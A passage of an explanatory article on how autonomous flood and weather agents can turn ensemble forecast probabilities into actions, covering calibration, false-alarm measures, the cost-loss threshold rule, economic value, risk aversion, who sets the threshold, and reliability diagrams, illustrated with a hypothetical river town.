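# How autonomous agents should act on uncertain hazard forecasts

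## What a hazard forecast tells an agent and what the agent must decide

A hazard forecast is an estimate of how likely a dangerous natural event, such as a flood or tornado, is in a particular place and period. People have traditionally decided how to act on these forecasts, but software now makes some of those decisions. An agent is software that takes or triggers actions itself, such as a computer that controls a flood barrier by one fixed rule, or a language model (a system trained on text, like those behind chatbots) that can operate tools. The agent receives a probability and must choose an action, and most actions, such as closing a flood gate, are either taken or not.

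In a hypothetical river town, a flood agent receives a forecast on Monday that gives a 15% chance of flooding on Thursday. The agent can close the flood gates, warn residents, start an evacuation or wait. Closing the gates will probably prove unnecessary, but it may still be right because shutting them for a day does much less harm than a flooded street. The same 15% chance could be far too low to justify moving people out of their homes. To choose, the agent needs to know the expense and disruption each action would cause and the damage it would prevent. The town has to supply that information because the forecast doesn't include it.

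### How many model runs become one probability

The 15% began as a count of model runs. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting measurements grow as a forecast model steps forward in time. Weather services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starts, producing an ensemble forecast, and use the spread of the results to estimate probabilities. *Medium Range Ensemble*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes 50 runs with small changes to the starting state and the model's physics, plus one control run without those changes, reaching up to 15 days ahead.

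To forecast a flood, hydrologists can feed the rainfall from each run into a model of the river and get 50 predicted water levels for Thursday. If 8 of the 50 are above flood level, the probability of a flood is 16%, which the town's forecasting service rounds to 15%.

A count out of 50 runs gives only a rough estimate of probability. If the true chance were exactly 16% and the runs were independent, the estimate would still typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, since the standard deviation is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 50) ≈ 0.052. An agent that changes its decision because the count rose from 7 to 9 is mostly reacting to noise. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* points out that an event no run predicts does not have a probability of zero, and that 1–2% may be a more sensible figure. The difference between 0% and 2% can matter a great deal for a hazard that could kill people.

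Someone also has to define the event. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* notes that the event threshold may correspond to the point at which the user has to act. In the town, that could be the water level, in metres, at which the first road floods. The event threshold is easy to confuse with the action threshold, which is the forecast probability above which the agent acts.

The probability also depends on the area and period it covers, sometimes by a lot. In ECMWF's examples, a 70% risk of heavy rain somewhere in Belgium can correspond to a 10% risk at Brussels Airport, and a 30% risk on each of three days can correspond to a 70% risk over the three days together. An agent can't simply add probabilities to get the combined figure. If the chance of rain is 40% in one period and 20% in the next, the chance of rain in at least one of them can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many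 runs are wet in both. If the two periods are independent, it is 52%. The reliable method is to count the runs that are wet in at least one period. The town's agent may therefore need two probabilities for the same storm, one for the street behind the gates and another for the whole district it might evacuate. If it receives only the published percentage, it can't work out the other.

### Calibration, base rate and lead time

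Forecast probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the forecast events happen. If the service's forecasts are calibrated, the town's river floods on about 15 of every 100 occasions when the service gives a 15% chance of flooding. Thursday's outcome alone can't show whether the 15% was right, since both a flood and a dry day are compatible with it. Probabilities taken from raw ensemble counts are often poorly calibrated. According to ECMWF, low probabilities are often too low and high ones too high, and forecasters can improve both by correcting them statistically against past observations.

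Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, though. Suppose the river floods on one day in a hundred. This is the base rate, or how often the event happens on average, without taking any forecast into account. A service that issued "1%" every day would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an agent choose which day to close the gates. A 15% forecast for Thursday is much more informative because it is fifteen times the base rate, even though Thursday is still much more likely to be dry.

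Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns, which is three days in the town's case. Many systems offer less. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) announced Google forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin City* (Costa, 2026) reports that a system to be piloted in Dublin could give 13 to 21 hours' warning. Lead time limits what an agent can still do. If the town needs two hours to close its gates and a full day to evacuate (illustrative figures), a 13-hour warning leaves enough time to close the gates but not for a complete evacuation.

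A long lead time also brings a sequence of forecasts, but a trend in them need not continue. According to ECMWF's guide, if the probability of an event was 5% on Saturday, 10% on Sunday and 15% on Monday, Tuesday's figure may rise, fall or stay the same. Monday's 15% already accounts for the possibility of a later increase. The guide advises forecasters to generally use the latest probability as it stands, or sometimes a weighted average of the last two or three. In its illustration, an event with a chance of about 40% six days ahead has a 60% chance of fading to zero in later forecasts.

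### Hits, misses and two different false-alarm figures

Once an agent has turned probabilities into actions, each occasion falls into one of four categories. If the town's agent closes the gates, the result is a hit if the flood comes and a false alarm if it doesn't. If the agent leaves them open, the result is a miss if the flood comes and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

The textbook case is Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts, which he began issuing twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884. *Finley Tornados*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, sets out his record.

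| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct rejections) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley claimed that his tornado forecasts had an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%, depending on the time and district. A critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. When an event is rare, correct forecasts of no event far outnumber all other outcomes, so the share of correct forecasts is close to meaningless. The hit rate, the share of events that an alarm preceded, is more informative. Finley's was 28 of 51, or 55%.

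Two measures of false alarms have almost the same name. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms not followed by an event, here 72 of 100, or 72%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster raised an alarm, here 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. Only the denominator differs. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a lesson for meteorologists, compares the false alarm rate to false positives on a medical test.

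Even specialists confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) used "false alarm rate" for the share of forecast events that did not occur, which is the false alarm ratio. They gave it as 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. A false alarm rate of 0.76 would instead mean that forecasters had issued warnings on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado occurred.

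The gap between the two figures comes largely from the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then

false alarm ratio = (1 − *b*)*F* / [(1 − *b*)*F* + *bH*].

Finley's base rate was 1.8%, which gives the 72% false alarm ratio above. If tornadoes had been ten times as common, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, the ratio would have been about 18%. An agent that guards against a rare hazard will therefore tend to have a high false alarm ratio even when it separates dangerous days from safe ones rather well. The ratio matters to residents who get the town's warnings, because they notice how many come to nothing. An engineer who wants to know how many dry days a year the gates will block the road needs the false alarm rate.

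If the agent's designers lower its action threshold, some misses become hits and some correct rejections become false alarms, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise. The table alone can't be used to choose the best threshold, because it counts a flooded street and a needlessly closed road as one case each. The best threshold depends on the cost of protecting and the loss that protecting would prevent.

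### Acting on equipment, warning people and advising officials

The agent's choice of an action doesn't always protect the town, though we have assumed so far that it does. The assumption holds for the gates, which close if the agent sends the command and the motors work. But a text message protects residents only if they read it, believe it and act on it. Evacuation requires another step if, as seems likely, the agent is only allowed to recommend it to the mayor, who must agree before anyone gets a message.

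An agent can have three roles: acting on equipment, warning people and advising an official. One piece of software can hold all three on the same afternoon. The agent controls whether protection happens only when it acts on equipment. In the other two roles, its value depends on what people do next. If 60% of households move their cars after a warning (illustrative), the warning can save at most those households' cars, and a threshold based on every household responding will be wrong. People also need time to act, so an official who takes three hours to approve an evacuation leaves three hours less to carry it out. False alarms don't affect how well a gate closes, but they may make residents less likely to respond to later warnings.

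Letting an agent drive the motors directly removes a human check. An official who reads a recommendation may notice that a sensor has failed or that a street market is blocking the gate, but an agent acting alone has only the checks that its designers built in.

### Weather agents in service in 2026

Agents have operated equipment for years, mostly on small jobs. *Real Time Controls of Stormwater Facilities in Oregon* (Nelson and Poresky, 2026) reviews ten years of ponds that store or release rainwater automatically. The controller combines water-level sensors with forecasts, including the probability of rain, to prepare each pond before a storm, then recalculates the minimum release minute by minute during the storm. The local water district started with two pilot ponds in 2016 and has since added two more. A similar pond in Florida uses National Weather Service forecasts to empty itself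 ahead of rain "without any human interaction" (ENR, *Public-Private Link Automates Stormwater Pond Management*). Such controllers handle one pond at a time and do much of their work in ordinary storms, so a single mistake usually does little harm.

China's MAZU system mainly fills the warning role. One version provides forecasts for the anchorages, channels and crane areas of the Doraleh Multi-Purpose Port in Djibouti. It can send warnings directly to frontline workers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026), but the announcement doesn't specify whether a person approves each one first. The announcement also lists MAZU's urban warning agent as in use in 35 countries and regions. That figure may include places that have only tested it, because a year earlier the developers' slides, the China Meteorological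 Administration's *AI Agent for Urban Multi-Hazard Early Warning* (2025), used the same number for members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that had "tested and evaluated" the agent. The announcement names seven countries where MAZU as a whole is deployed, which is probably a better guide to routine use. The slides also show a language model drafting disaster-prevention guides, and AI-written bulletins that a user, rather than the agent, shares to social media with one click.

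National weather services seem most comfortable letting agents advise. Aletihad's *NCM launches country's first Agentic AI assistants for meteorological sector* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' National Centre of Meteorology put two assistants into its forecasting centres in June 2026. Al-Rasid monitors weather stations, radar, satellites and seismic networks around the clock and alerts staff when a reading crosses a set limit. The Forecaster Assistant compares several global models, analyses their disagreements and drafts bulletins. Neither may publish anything without a specialist's approval. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, software recommends how much water to release from a reservoir before a storm. Releasing too much risks a shortage afterwards, while releasing too little leaves no room for the flood. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks*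 (2026) reports that the software updates its recommendation every five minutes.

This caution matches what people at the WMO expect. Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the Future*, think some routine forecasts might become fully automatic, while experts will probably still scrutinize warnings about threats to lives and property. Language-model agents that forecast floods are at an earlier stage. Shan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is it ready to apply Large Language Models to frontline hydro practice?*, describe one that they were still testing in a single catchment in March.

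Galveston County, Texas, has a flood system that "can be configured" to set off sirens, warning lights and barriers by itself, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *AI-powered flood warning system goes live in Texas*. Route Fifty's *Local Texas officials turn to AI to enhance flood management* (2026) quotes an executive at the vendor, Simplicity Integration, as saying that the platform will also text residents when water approaches a level that officials have chosen. As described, the system could operate equipment and warn the public without human intervention, but the installed hardware is more modest. By 20 May the local drainage district had installed seven water sensors, which officials said could help residents follow rising water in real time, according to KPRC's *Galveston County installs AI-powered flood sensors in Friendswood, League City* (2026). GovTech's *AI Flood Warning System Goes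 Live in Galveston County* reports that the contract is a $49,500 pilot for eight sensors.

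## Setting the probability at which to act

The town's agent can work out whether Monday's 15% chance of a flood justifies closing the gates once it knows what a closure costs and how much damage a flood would do. Suppose each closure costs 20,000 in wages, diverted traffic and lost trade, and a flood does 400,000 of damage if the gates are open and none if they are closed. All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.

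### The cost-loss rule

*C* is the cost of protecting, *L* is the loss from an unprotected event, and *p* is the forecast probability. *C* and *L* determine the cost of each combination of action and outcome.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Gates closed | *C* = 20,000 | *C* = 20,000 |
| Gates open | *L* = 400,000 | 0 |

Closing the gates costs *C* whatever the river does. Leaving them open costs *L* if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, so over many occasions with the same forecast probability it costs *pL* on average. Closing is cheaper when *C* < *pL*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

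act when *p* > *C*/*L*.

The rule sets the action threshold at *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio. For the gates, this is 20,000/400,000, or 5%. At a 15% chance of flooding, leaving the gates open would cost 60,000 on average, three times as much as closing them, so the agent should close them. At 3%, leaving them open would cost only 12,000 on average, so the agent should leave them open and accept that about 3 in 100 such occasions will end in a flood.

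A 50% threshold for shutting a road, which many people would choose, is right only when the loss is twice the cost. For these gates, that would mean a flood that did 40,000 of damage. The rule doesn't include the base rate because a calibrated forecast already reflects it.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the idea to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, credit the modern model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Glahn (2004) counts Thompson's paper among the landmarks of the field. Murphy showed that if forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no other threshold does better than the user's cost-loss ratio.

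### Protection that leaves some damage

Closed gates may not keep everything dry, since water can also come up through the drains. Let *R* be the residual loss, meaning the damage a flood still does when the gates are closed. Closing now costs *C* + *pR* on average, and leaving them open still costs *pL*. Closing is cheaper when *C* < *p*(*L* − *R*), so the threshold becomes

*C*/(*L* − *R*).

If water coming through the drains still causes 200,000 of damage, closing prevents only the other 200,000, and the town's threshold doubles to 20,000/200,000, or 10%. Monday's 15% is still above that threshold, but closing now saves only 10,000 on average, compared with 40,000 under full protection.

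Only the damage that the action can prevent belongs in the denominator. If the river would do 10 million of damage across the district but the gates protect one street, the threshold for closing them depends only on the damage they would prevent on that street. *R* can also account for unreliable equipment. If the motors fail one time in ten, the average residual loss is 40,000 and the threshold is about 5.6%. If *R* reached 380,000, the threshold would be 100%, so closing the gates would never save money.

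People who build classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, use the same rule with different symbols. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it from a table of four costs like the one above. Let *c*_FP be the extra cost of a false positive, compared with rightly doing nothing, and *c*_FN the extra cost of a miss, compared with acting in time. The threshold is

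*c*_FP/(*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

A needless closure costs *C* more than leaving the gates open on a dry day, so *c*_FP = *C*. A missed flood costs *L*, but closing the gates would have cost *C*, so *c*_FN = *L* − *C*. The two add up to *L*, so the threshold is *C*/*L* as before, or 20,000/(20,000 + 380,000) = 5%. If closing the gates still leaves a residual loss *R*, *c*_FN is *L* − *R* − *C*, here 180,000, and the threshold is again 10%.

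It is easy to use the whole loss *L* for *c*_FN by mistake. This hardly matters for the gates, where the threshold would be 4.8%, but for an action that costs half of what it saves, the threshold would fall from 50% to 33%. Elkan attributes such errors to cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines. The confusion also appears in scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to a popular machine-learning library, in which a false positive costs 1, a miss costs 5 and correct decisions cost nothing. The guide cites Elkan for a threshold of "1/5 of the cost ratio", but Elkan's formula gives 1/6 for these costs. A threshold of 1/5 would be right if 5 were the whole loss.

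### Why a correct threshold produces many false alarms

If the forecast is exactly 5% on twenty occasions, closing the gates every time costs 400,000 and prevents, on average, one flood that would have done 400,000 of damage. The town breaks even, although nineteen of the closures are needless. At 15%, seventeen would be needless, and the town would spend 400,000 to prevent 1.2 million of damage.

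If the forecasts are calibrated, the false alarm ratio is one minus the average forecast probability on the occasions when the agent acts. With a 5% threshold, the ratio could be as high as 95% even if the forecast and the agent are both working correctly. An official who saw that no hazard had followed 85% of closures, and raised the threshold to 50% in response, would make the town poorer.

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts look much better judged this way. Assume each occasion of protection cost a twentieth of the loss from an unprotected tornado. By CAWCR's counts, never protecting would have cost the equivalent of 51 full losses. Following Finley would have cost 28: 5 for protecting on the hundred occasions he forecast a tornado, and 23 for the tornadoes he missed.

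The calculation assumes that a false alarm costs only *C*, which is reasonable for a gate but not always for a public warning. Roulston and Smith find in *The boy who cried wolf* that, in one simple case, the best threshold is about 58% when the effect of false alarms on people's response is included.

### What a forecast is worth to one user

A town that pays for forecasts will want to know how much they save it. Relative economic value is the saving from using a forecast as a share of the saving a perfect forecast would give. The saving counts from the best the user could do knowing only the base rate, which is to protect always or never, whichever is cheaper. In symbols,

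*V* = (*E*_base − *E*_forecast)/(*E*_base − *E*_perfect),

where each *E* is an average expense. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as perfect, 0 means it is no better than the base rate, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it.

Suppose the river floods on 2% of wet-season days, and the agent has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.03. Over 1,000 such days, the agent closes the gates for 16 of the 20 floods and closes them needlessly on about 29 of the 980 days without a flood.

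| Strategy | Closures | Unprotected floods | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 20 | 8,000,000 |
| Always close | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000,000 |
| Use the forecasts | 45.4 | 4 | 2,508,000 |
| Use perfect forecasts | 20 | 0 | 400,000 |

Without forecasts, the town should never close the gates. The forecasts save it 5,492,000 out of a possible 7,600,000, so their relative economic value is about 0.72, even though about 65% of the closures are false alarms.

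The general formula needs only four numbers. With *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *r* for the cost-loss ratio,

*V* = [min(*r*, *b*) − *Fr*(1 − *b*) + *Hb*(1 − *r*) − *b*] / [min(*r*, *b*) − *br*].

The town's figures give (0.02 − 0.00147 + 0.0152 − 0.02)/(0.02 − 0.001) = 0.01373/0.019, which is 0.72 again. If protection leaves a residual loss *R*, the same formula works with *r* = *C*/(*L* − *R*).

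The formula also shows that reducing false alarms could leave the town worse off. Suppose a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.005 and the hit rate to 0.5. The share of closures that were false would drop from 65% to about 33%, but the relative economic value would fall from 0.72 to 0.49. The six extra missed floods would cost 2.4 million, far more than the town would save on closures.

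*Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking software `scores`, uses the example of a stretch of British motorway in the winter of 1995–96. Gritting the road cost £20,000 a night, and a frost on an untreated road cost £160,000, a ratio of 12.5%. The frost forecasts were right on 67 of 77 nights. Yet their relative economic value was only 0.23, because frost came on 43% of nights and gritting every night, which would have cost £1.54 million, was already a decent strategy. Following the forecasts cost £1.34 million, and nearly half of that came from four missed frosts.

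### Why users of one forecast need different thresholds

Those motorway forecasts were yes-or-no, so they set the same threshold for everybody. Frost still came on 4 of the 42 nights forecast to be frost-free, or 9.5%. The gritting crews' ratio of 12.5% was just above that, so they gained a little by staying at home on those nights. Anyone with a ratio below 9.5% would have done better to ignore the forecasts and protect every night.

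Many users have low ratios. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02–0.05 for orchards and 0.01–0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. For five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain, a single run of ECMWF's model gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. An ensemble lets each user pick a threshold, and in the same test all users gained more from the ensemble than from the single run.

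Other comparisons also favor ensembles, even over single forecasts with finer detail. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found that ECMWF's ensemble beat its high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio for summer rain over Europe. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares an ensemble of 14 coarse runs with one finer run that needed similar computing power. One day ahead, the finer run was better for users whose potential loss was two to five times the cost of protection. From three days ahead, the ensemble was better for all users.

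An ensemble loses much of this advantage if its users all act at the same probability. Laugesen and colleagues tested river forecasts for the upper Murray in Australia, where water agencies use a set of fixed thresholds. A user with a ratio of 0.8 got a value of about 0.6 when acting at 90%, but did worse than with no forecast when acting at 10%. A user with a ratio of 0.1 did better than with no forecast when acting at 10%, but worse when acting at 90%. Every user came close to the best possible value by setting the threshold equal to their ratio.

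Low thresholds also require more model runs. With 50 runs, each run that shows a flood adds two percentage points to the forecast probability, so the town's agent closes the gates when at least three do. With 10 runs, it would close them if a single run showed a flood. In Richardson's simulations, going from 10 runs to 50 helped users in general, and going further mainly helped those with low ratios. For an event with a base rate of 1%, ensembles of several hundred runs could still help.

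Choosing a forecast by its average score is therefore risky. In one of Richardson's examples, five-day forecasts of rain heavy enough to have a base rate of 2% had a skill score of only 0.06. That score equals the average value to users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, most of whom have no use for forecasts of such a rare event. For the users the forecasts suited best, the value was around 0.6. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, found no clear relationship between the usual accuracy ranking of influenza models and their value to someone deciding whether to prepare for a severe season. Only one of the seven seasons with forecasts was severe, so their ranking by value is uncertain. Their explanation, which is firmer, is that common accuracy scores penalise forecasting too high and too low equally, while how much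 each error matters depends on the user's cost-loss ratio.

### Where the assumptions fail

The simple rule covers two actions and one kind of flood. Real floods vary in depth, and averaging them can hide the importance of rare, deep floods. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shallow flood, in which closing the gates would save 100,000, and a 1% chance of a deep one, in which it would save 3 million. The expected saving is 10,000 + 30,000 = 40,000, twice the cost of closing, and three quarters of it comes from the deep flood. An agent with a forecast of the whole range of water levels should likewise weight the saving at each level by its probability and add up the results. If it has several possible actions, it should choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

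The derivation also treats each day separately, which is often wrong for floods because wet days come in runs. If the gates are already closed, keeping them shut for another day might cost only 5,000, which lowers the threshold to 1.25%. If Thursday's flood has already ruined the ground floors, a second one on Friday might cause only 100,000 in further damage, which raises the threshold to 20%. An agent that used 5% throughout would open the gates too soon in the first case and close them too readily in the second.

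The biggest practical difficulty is that hardly anyone knows *C* and *L*. According to the scores tutorial, real cost-loss figures are "nearly non-existent", partly because they are commercially or politically sensitive. The agent can often manage without exact figures, because the rule is equivalent to acting when the preventable loss exceeds *C*/*p*. At 15%, the agent should close the gates if that would prevent more than about 133,000 of damage. The town's engineers may be sure that it would without knowing whether the true figure is 300,000 or 500,000.

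Errors in *L* matter only when the forecast falls between the agent's threshold and the correct one. If the true loss is 200,000 and the town has assumed 400,000, the agent wrongly closes the gates at probabilities between 5% and 10%, and each mistake costs at most 10,000 on average. If the true loss is 800,000, the agent wrongly leaves them open between 2.5% and 5%, and each mistake costs up to 20,000 on average. So when the loss is very uncertain, overestimating it is probably safer than underestimating it.

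### Risk aversion and graded spending

The rule minimises average expense, which makes it neutral towards risk. Under it, a 5% chance of losing 400,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 20,000. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. Economists describe this preference with a utility function, a scale on which losing 400,000 can be more than twenty times as bad as losing 20,000.

Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, use a standard function in which one number, *A*, sets the strength of the aversion. When protection is complete, the threshold becomes

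(e^(*AC*) − 1)/(e^(*AL*) − 1),

which approaches *C*/*L* as *A* approaches zero and falls as *A* grows. The size of *A* means little by itself. It is easier to ask how much the town council would pay to escape an even chance of losing 400,000.

| Most the council would pay to escape the gamble | Threshold for closing the gates |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (neutral towards risk) | 5% |
| about 248,000 | 3.0% |
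| about 287,000 | 1.6% |

Even moderate aversion can therefore cut the threshold by a third or more. Matte and colleagues found that how much this matters in practice depends on the forecasts. They simulated flood spending on the Montmorency River in Quebec using forecasts from 2011 to 2014, with damage divided into twelve classes and a simulated official who chose how much to spend. They compared ensembles driven by weather forecasts with simpler ones, made by adding a spread based on past errors to a single river forecast.

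The weather-driven ensembles were more accurate at most lead times, and a risk-neutral official did better with them than with no forecast. But they often included a few extreme flows that never occurred, and a strongly risk-averse official spent heavily to guard against those. When potential losses were at the low end of the range tested, the risk-averse official would have been better off with no forecast. In many of the other cases, that official did best with the simpler ensembles.

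Laugesen and colleagues studied the same questions with a measure called relative utility value. It uses the formula for relative economic value with utility in place of money, and gives the same result when the decision is yes or no, the user is neutral towards risk and the other simplifying assumptions hold. They applied it to the Murray forecasts and compared yes-or-no decisions with spending graded by flow. In the second week ahead, the forecasts had negative value for users with ratios above 0.6 if they could only act or not act, but positive value if they could vary their spending.

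In the Murray study, risk aversion made little difference to yes-or-no decisions about moderately high flows. For flows in about the top 2% of the record, where the damage was greatest, it usually made the forecasts more valuable. This seems to conflict with the Quebec result, but the Murray forecasts had been statistically corrected to make them reliable, whereas all the Quebec systems predicted floods too often. Matte and colleagues think a similar correction would probably have helped in Quebec. Each study covers a single river, and the Murray study used an invented damage curve, so neither can supply a threshold for another town. They suggest that a risk-averse agent needs especially trustworthy forecasts of extremes, because it spends the most to avoid them.

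Risk neutrality seems a fair starting point for the town's gates, because the agent closes them dozens of times and many towns could absorb a loss of 400,000. For a flood that could bankrupt the town, the council has good reason to choose a lower threshold.

### Pricing lives and deciding who sets the ratio

So far the losses have included only property damage. Palmer and Richardson accept that disasters also cause human suffering, but point out that the calculation still needs a number for *L*. Governments often base this number on the average amount they are willing to spend to prevent one death. Suppose that closing the gates prevents an average of one death in every fifty floods, and that the council uses 5 million per death prevented. That adds 100,000 to *L* and lowers the threshold from 5% to 4%.

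Any threshold the councillors choose implies a price on a life, even if some of them refuse to set one. If they tell the agent to close the gates at 1%, they are treating the preventable loss as 2 million, of which 400,000 is property. The other 1.6 million, spread over 0.02 deaths, comes to 80 million per death prevented. They may be content with that, but if the same money would save more lives spent on a dangerous road junction, the 1% threshold is hard to defend as the humane choice.

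Spending records sometimes show that officials already consider more than property damage. Matte and colleagues found that Quebec City spent more on the Montmorency flood of 2014 than the property damage their curve predicted. Nobody had ever died in a flood on that river, so they attributed the difference to benefits such as less stress and more trust in the authorities, though the city may simply have overspent. To account for these benefits, they multiplied the damage by factors from 1.5 to 10, a wide range that mostly reflects how uncertain the value of the benefits is.

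A stronger objection to the ratio than discomfort with prices is that *C* and *L* are totals, and the people who bear *C* may not be the ones who avoid *L*. Shopkeepers on the closed road lose trade each time the gates shut, while residents by the river stay dry. A 5% threshold can be right for the town as a whole and still unfair to the shopkeepers unless the town compensates them. Some protective actions, especially evacuation, can also kill people, so *C* may need to include deaths too.

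These are political choices, and the people who answer for the town should make them, probably the council, with engineers to estimate the damage. The forecasting service shouldn't make them by adjusting its probabilities. Matte and colleagues insist that forecasters should issue the best forecast they can and leave the course of action to the user. If the service raised 3% to 6% to be safe, the agent would close the gates on a day when they should stay open by the council's own figures, and nobody at the town hall would know why.

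The software's supplier can also set the threshold without anyone deciding that it should. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to acting when the probability reaches 50%. A town that installed such a classifier unchanged would in effect be valuing its flood loss at 40,000. A language model asked to judge whether a forecast is "serious enough" would also be setting a threshold, but less visibly, and the threshold might change from day to day.

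Richardson suggests a way to find the council's preferences without pricing every consequence. Someone offers the councillors a hypothetical choice between paying for a closure and running a stated risk of the flood, then changes the risk until they have no preference between the two. The probability at that point is their threshold, and it already reflects their aversion to risk and how much they value lives. But people's choices often depart from utility theory, as Laugesen and colleagues acknowledge, so the threshold may change with the wording of the question.

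The councillors' answer and the calculated ratio are therefore both useful. If the councillors say 1% and the engineers' figures give 5%, either the figures leave something out or the councillors haven't thought about how often the road would close. Once they settle on a threshold, the town should store it in the agent's settings with *C*, *L* and *R*. If a contractor then seals the drains and the residual loss falls from 200,000 to nothing, the agent's threshold should fall from 10% to 5% the same day.

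## Checking the forecast's probabilities and testing the rule on past cases

The town's agent closes the flood gates when the forecast probability is above 5%. That threshold is right only if floods follow about 5% of forecasts near 5%. Suppose the town checks its records and finds that floods followed 12% of those forecasts. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.) When two of the 50 runs show a flood, the agent receives a probability of 4% and leaves the gates open, because the average loss is 16,000 and closing them costs 20,000. If the true chance is 12%, the average loss from leaving them open is 48,000.

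Errors at other probabilities matter much less for the gates. If the river floods on only 45% of the occasions when the forecast gives 60%, the agent is still right to close the gates. A forecast can therefore have a good overall calibration score and still be wrong in the narrow range where an error could change whether the gates close.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. To draw one, an analyst groups past forecasts with similar probabilities and calculates how often the event happened in each group. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. The event happened more often than forecast where points lie above the diagonal and less often where they lie below it.

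The town's records cover 2,000 wet-season days.

| Runs showing a flood | Forecast probability | Days | Floods | Share of days with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,800 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 2 or 3 | about 5% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 4 or more | 8% or higher | 75 | 25 | 33% |

Floods followed 12% of the forecasts of about 5%, which puts that point well above the diagonal, but it is based on only six floods. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, so the forecasts are probably too low, though the town can't say by how much. For days when a single run showed a flood, the interval runs from 3% to 15%, so the town can't tell from its records whether one run is enough to justify closing the gates.

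The choice of groups can also change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger using 9, 10 and 11 equal groups, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their solution is to derive the groups from the data. The method sorts the forecasts by probability and, wherever a higher forecast has a lower event frequency than the one below it, merges the two and uses their combined frequency, repeating this until the frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They also simulate many sets of outcomes, assuming the forecasts are calibrated, to draw a band around the diagonal. Chance alone would rarely put a calibrated forecast's curve well outside that band. The simulation treats cases as independent, so the band is probably too narrow for floods that arrive in the same wet week.

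A small ensemble flattens the diagram even when nothing is wrong with the model. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated forecasts that were perfectly calibrated by construction, and the curve became flatter as they cut the number of runs from 250 to 51 and then 11. A high count of runs is partly luck, so events follow it less often than the count suggests, and the reverse holds for low counts. With *m* runs and forecast probabilities *p*, the slope to expect from a perfect model is

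1 − mean[*p*(1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1)] / variance(*p*).

For a flood with a base rate of 2%, whose true probability varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the slope is about 0.92 with 50 runs and 0.69 with 10. Model developers should compare their diagram with that slope rather than with the diagonal. The agent shouldn't make this allowance for chance, because its decisions depend on how often floods follow the count it actually receives.

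### How a narrow ensemble turns 12% into 5%

When a forecast's low probabilities are too low, the usual reason is that its runs are too similar. Suppose the average run puts Thursday's peak 1 m below flood level, and the runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.61 m. If they follow a bell curve, 5% of them reach flood level. But if the errors in past forecasts of the peak have a standard deviation of 0.85 m, the chance of a flood is 12%.

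The same error matters far more at higher water levels. A severe flood, which the town gets about once in five years, needs a peak 2 m above the average run. The chance of that is 0.05% based on the narrow ensemble and 0.9% based on the record of past errors, about eighteen times as high.

Forecasters often test for this by comparing the spread of the runs with the size of the errors. The test is useful but can mislead. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, examined forecasts that looked too narrow on the standard checks. Adding spread made the forecasts pass those checks, but their probabilities were still unreliable. Mapping the forecast distribution onto the observed one did make them reliable. The town should therefore check both the spread and the reliability of the probabilities near its own threshold.

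### Recalibrating on past forecasts

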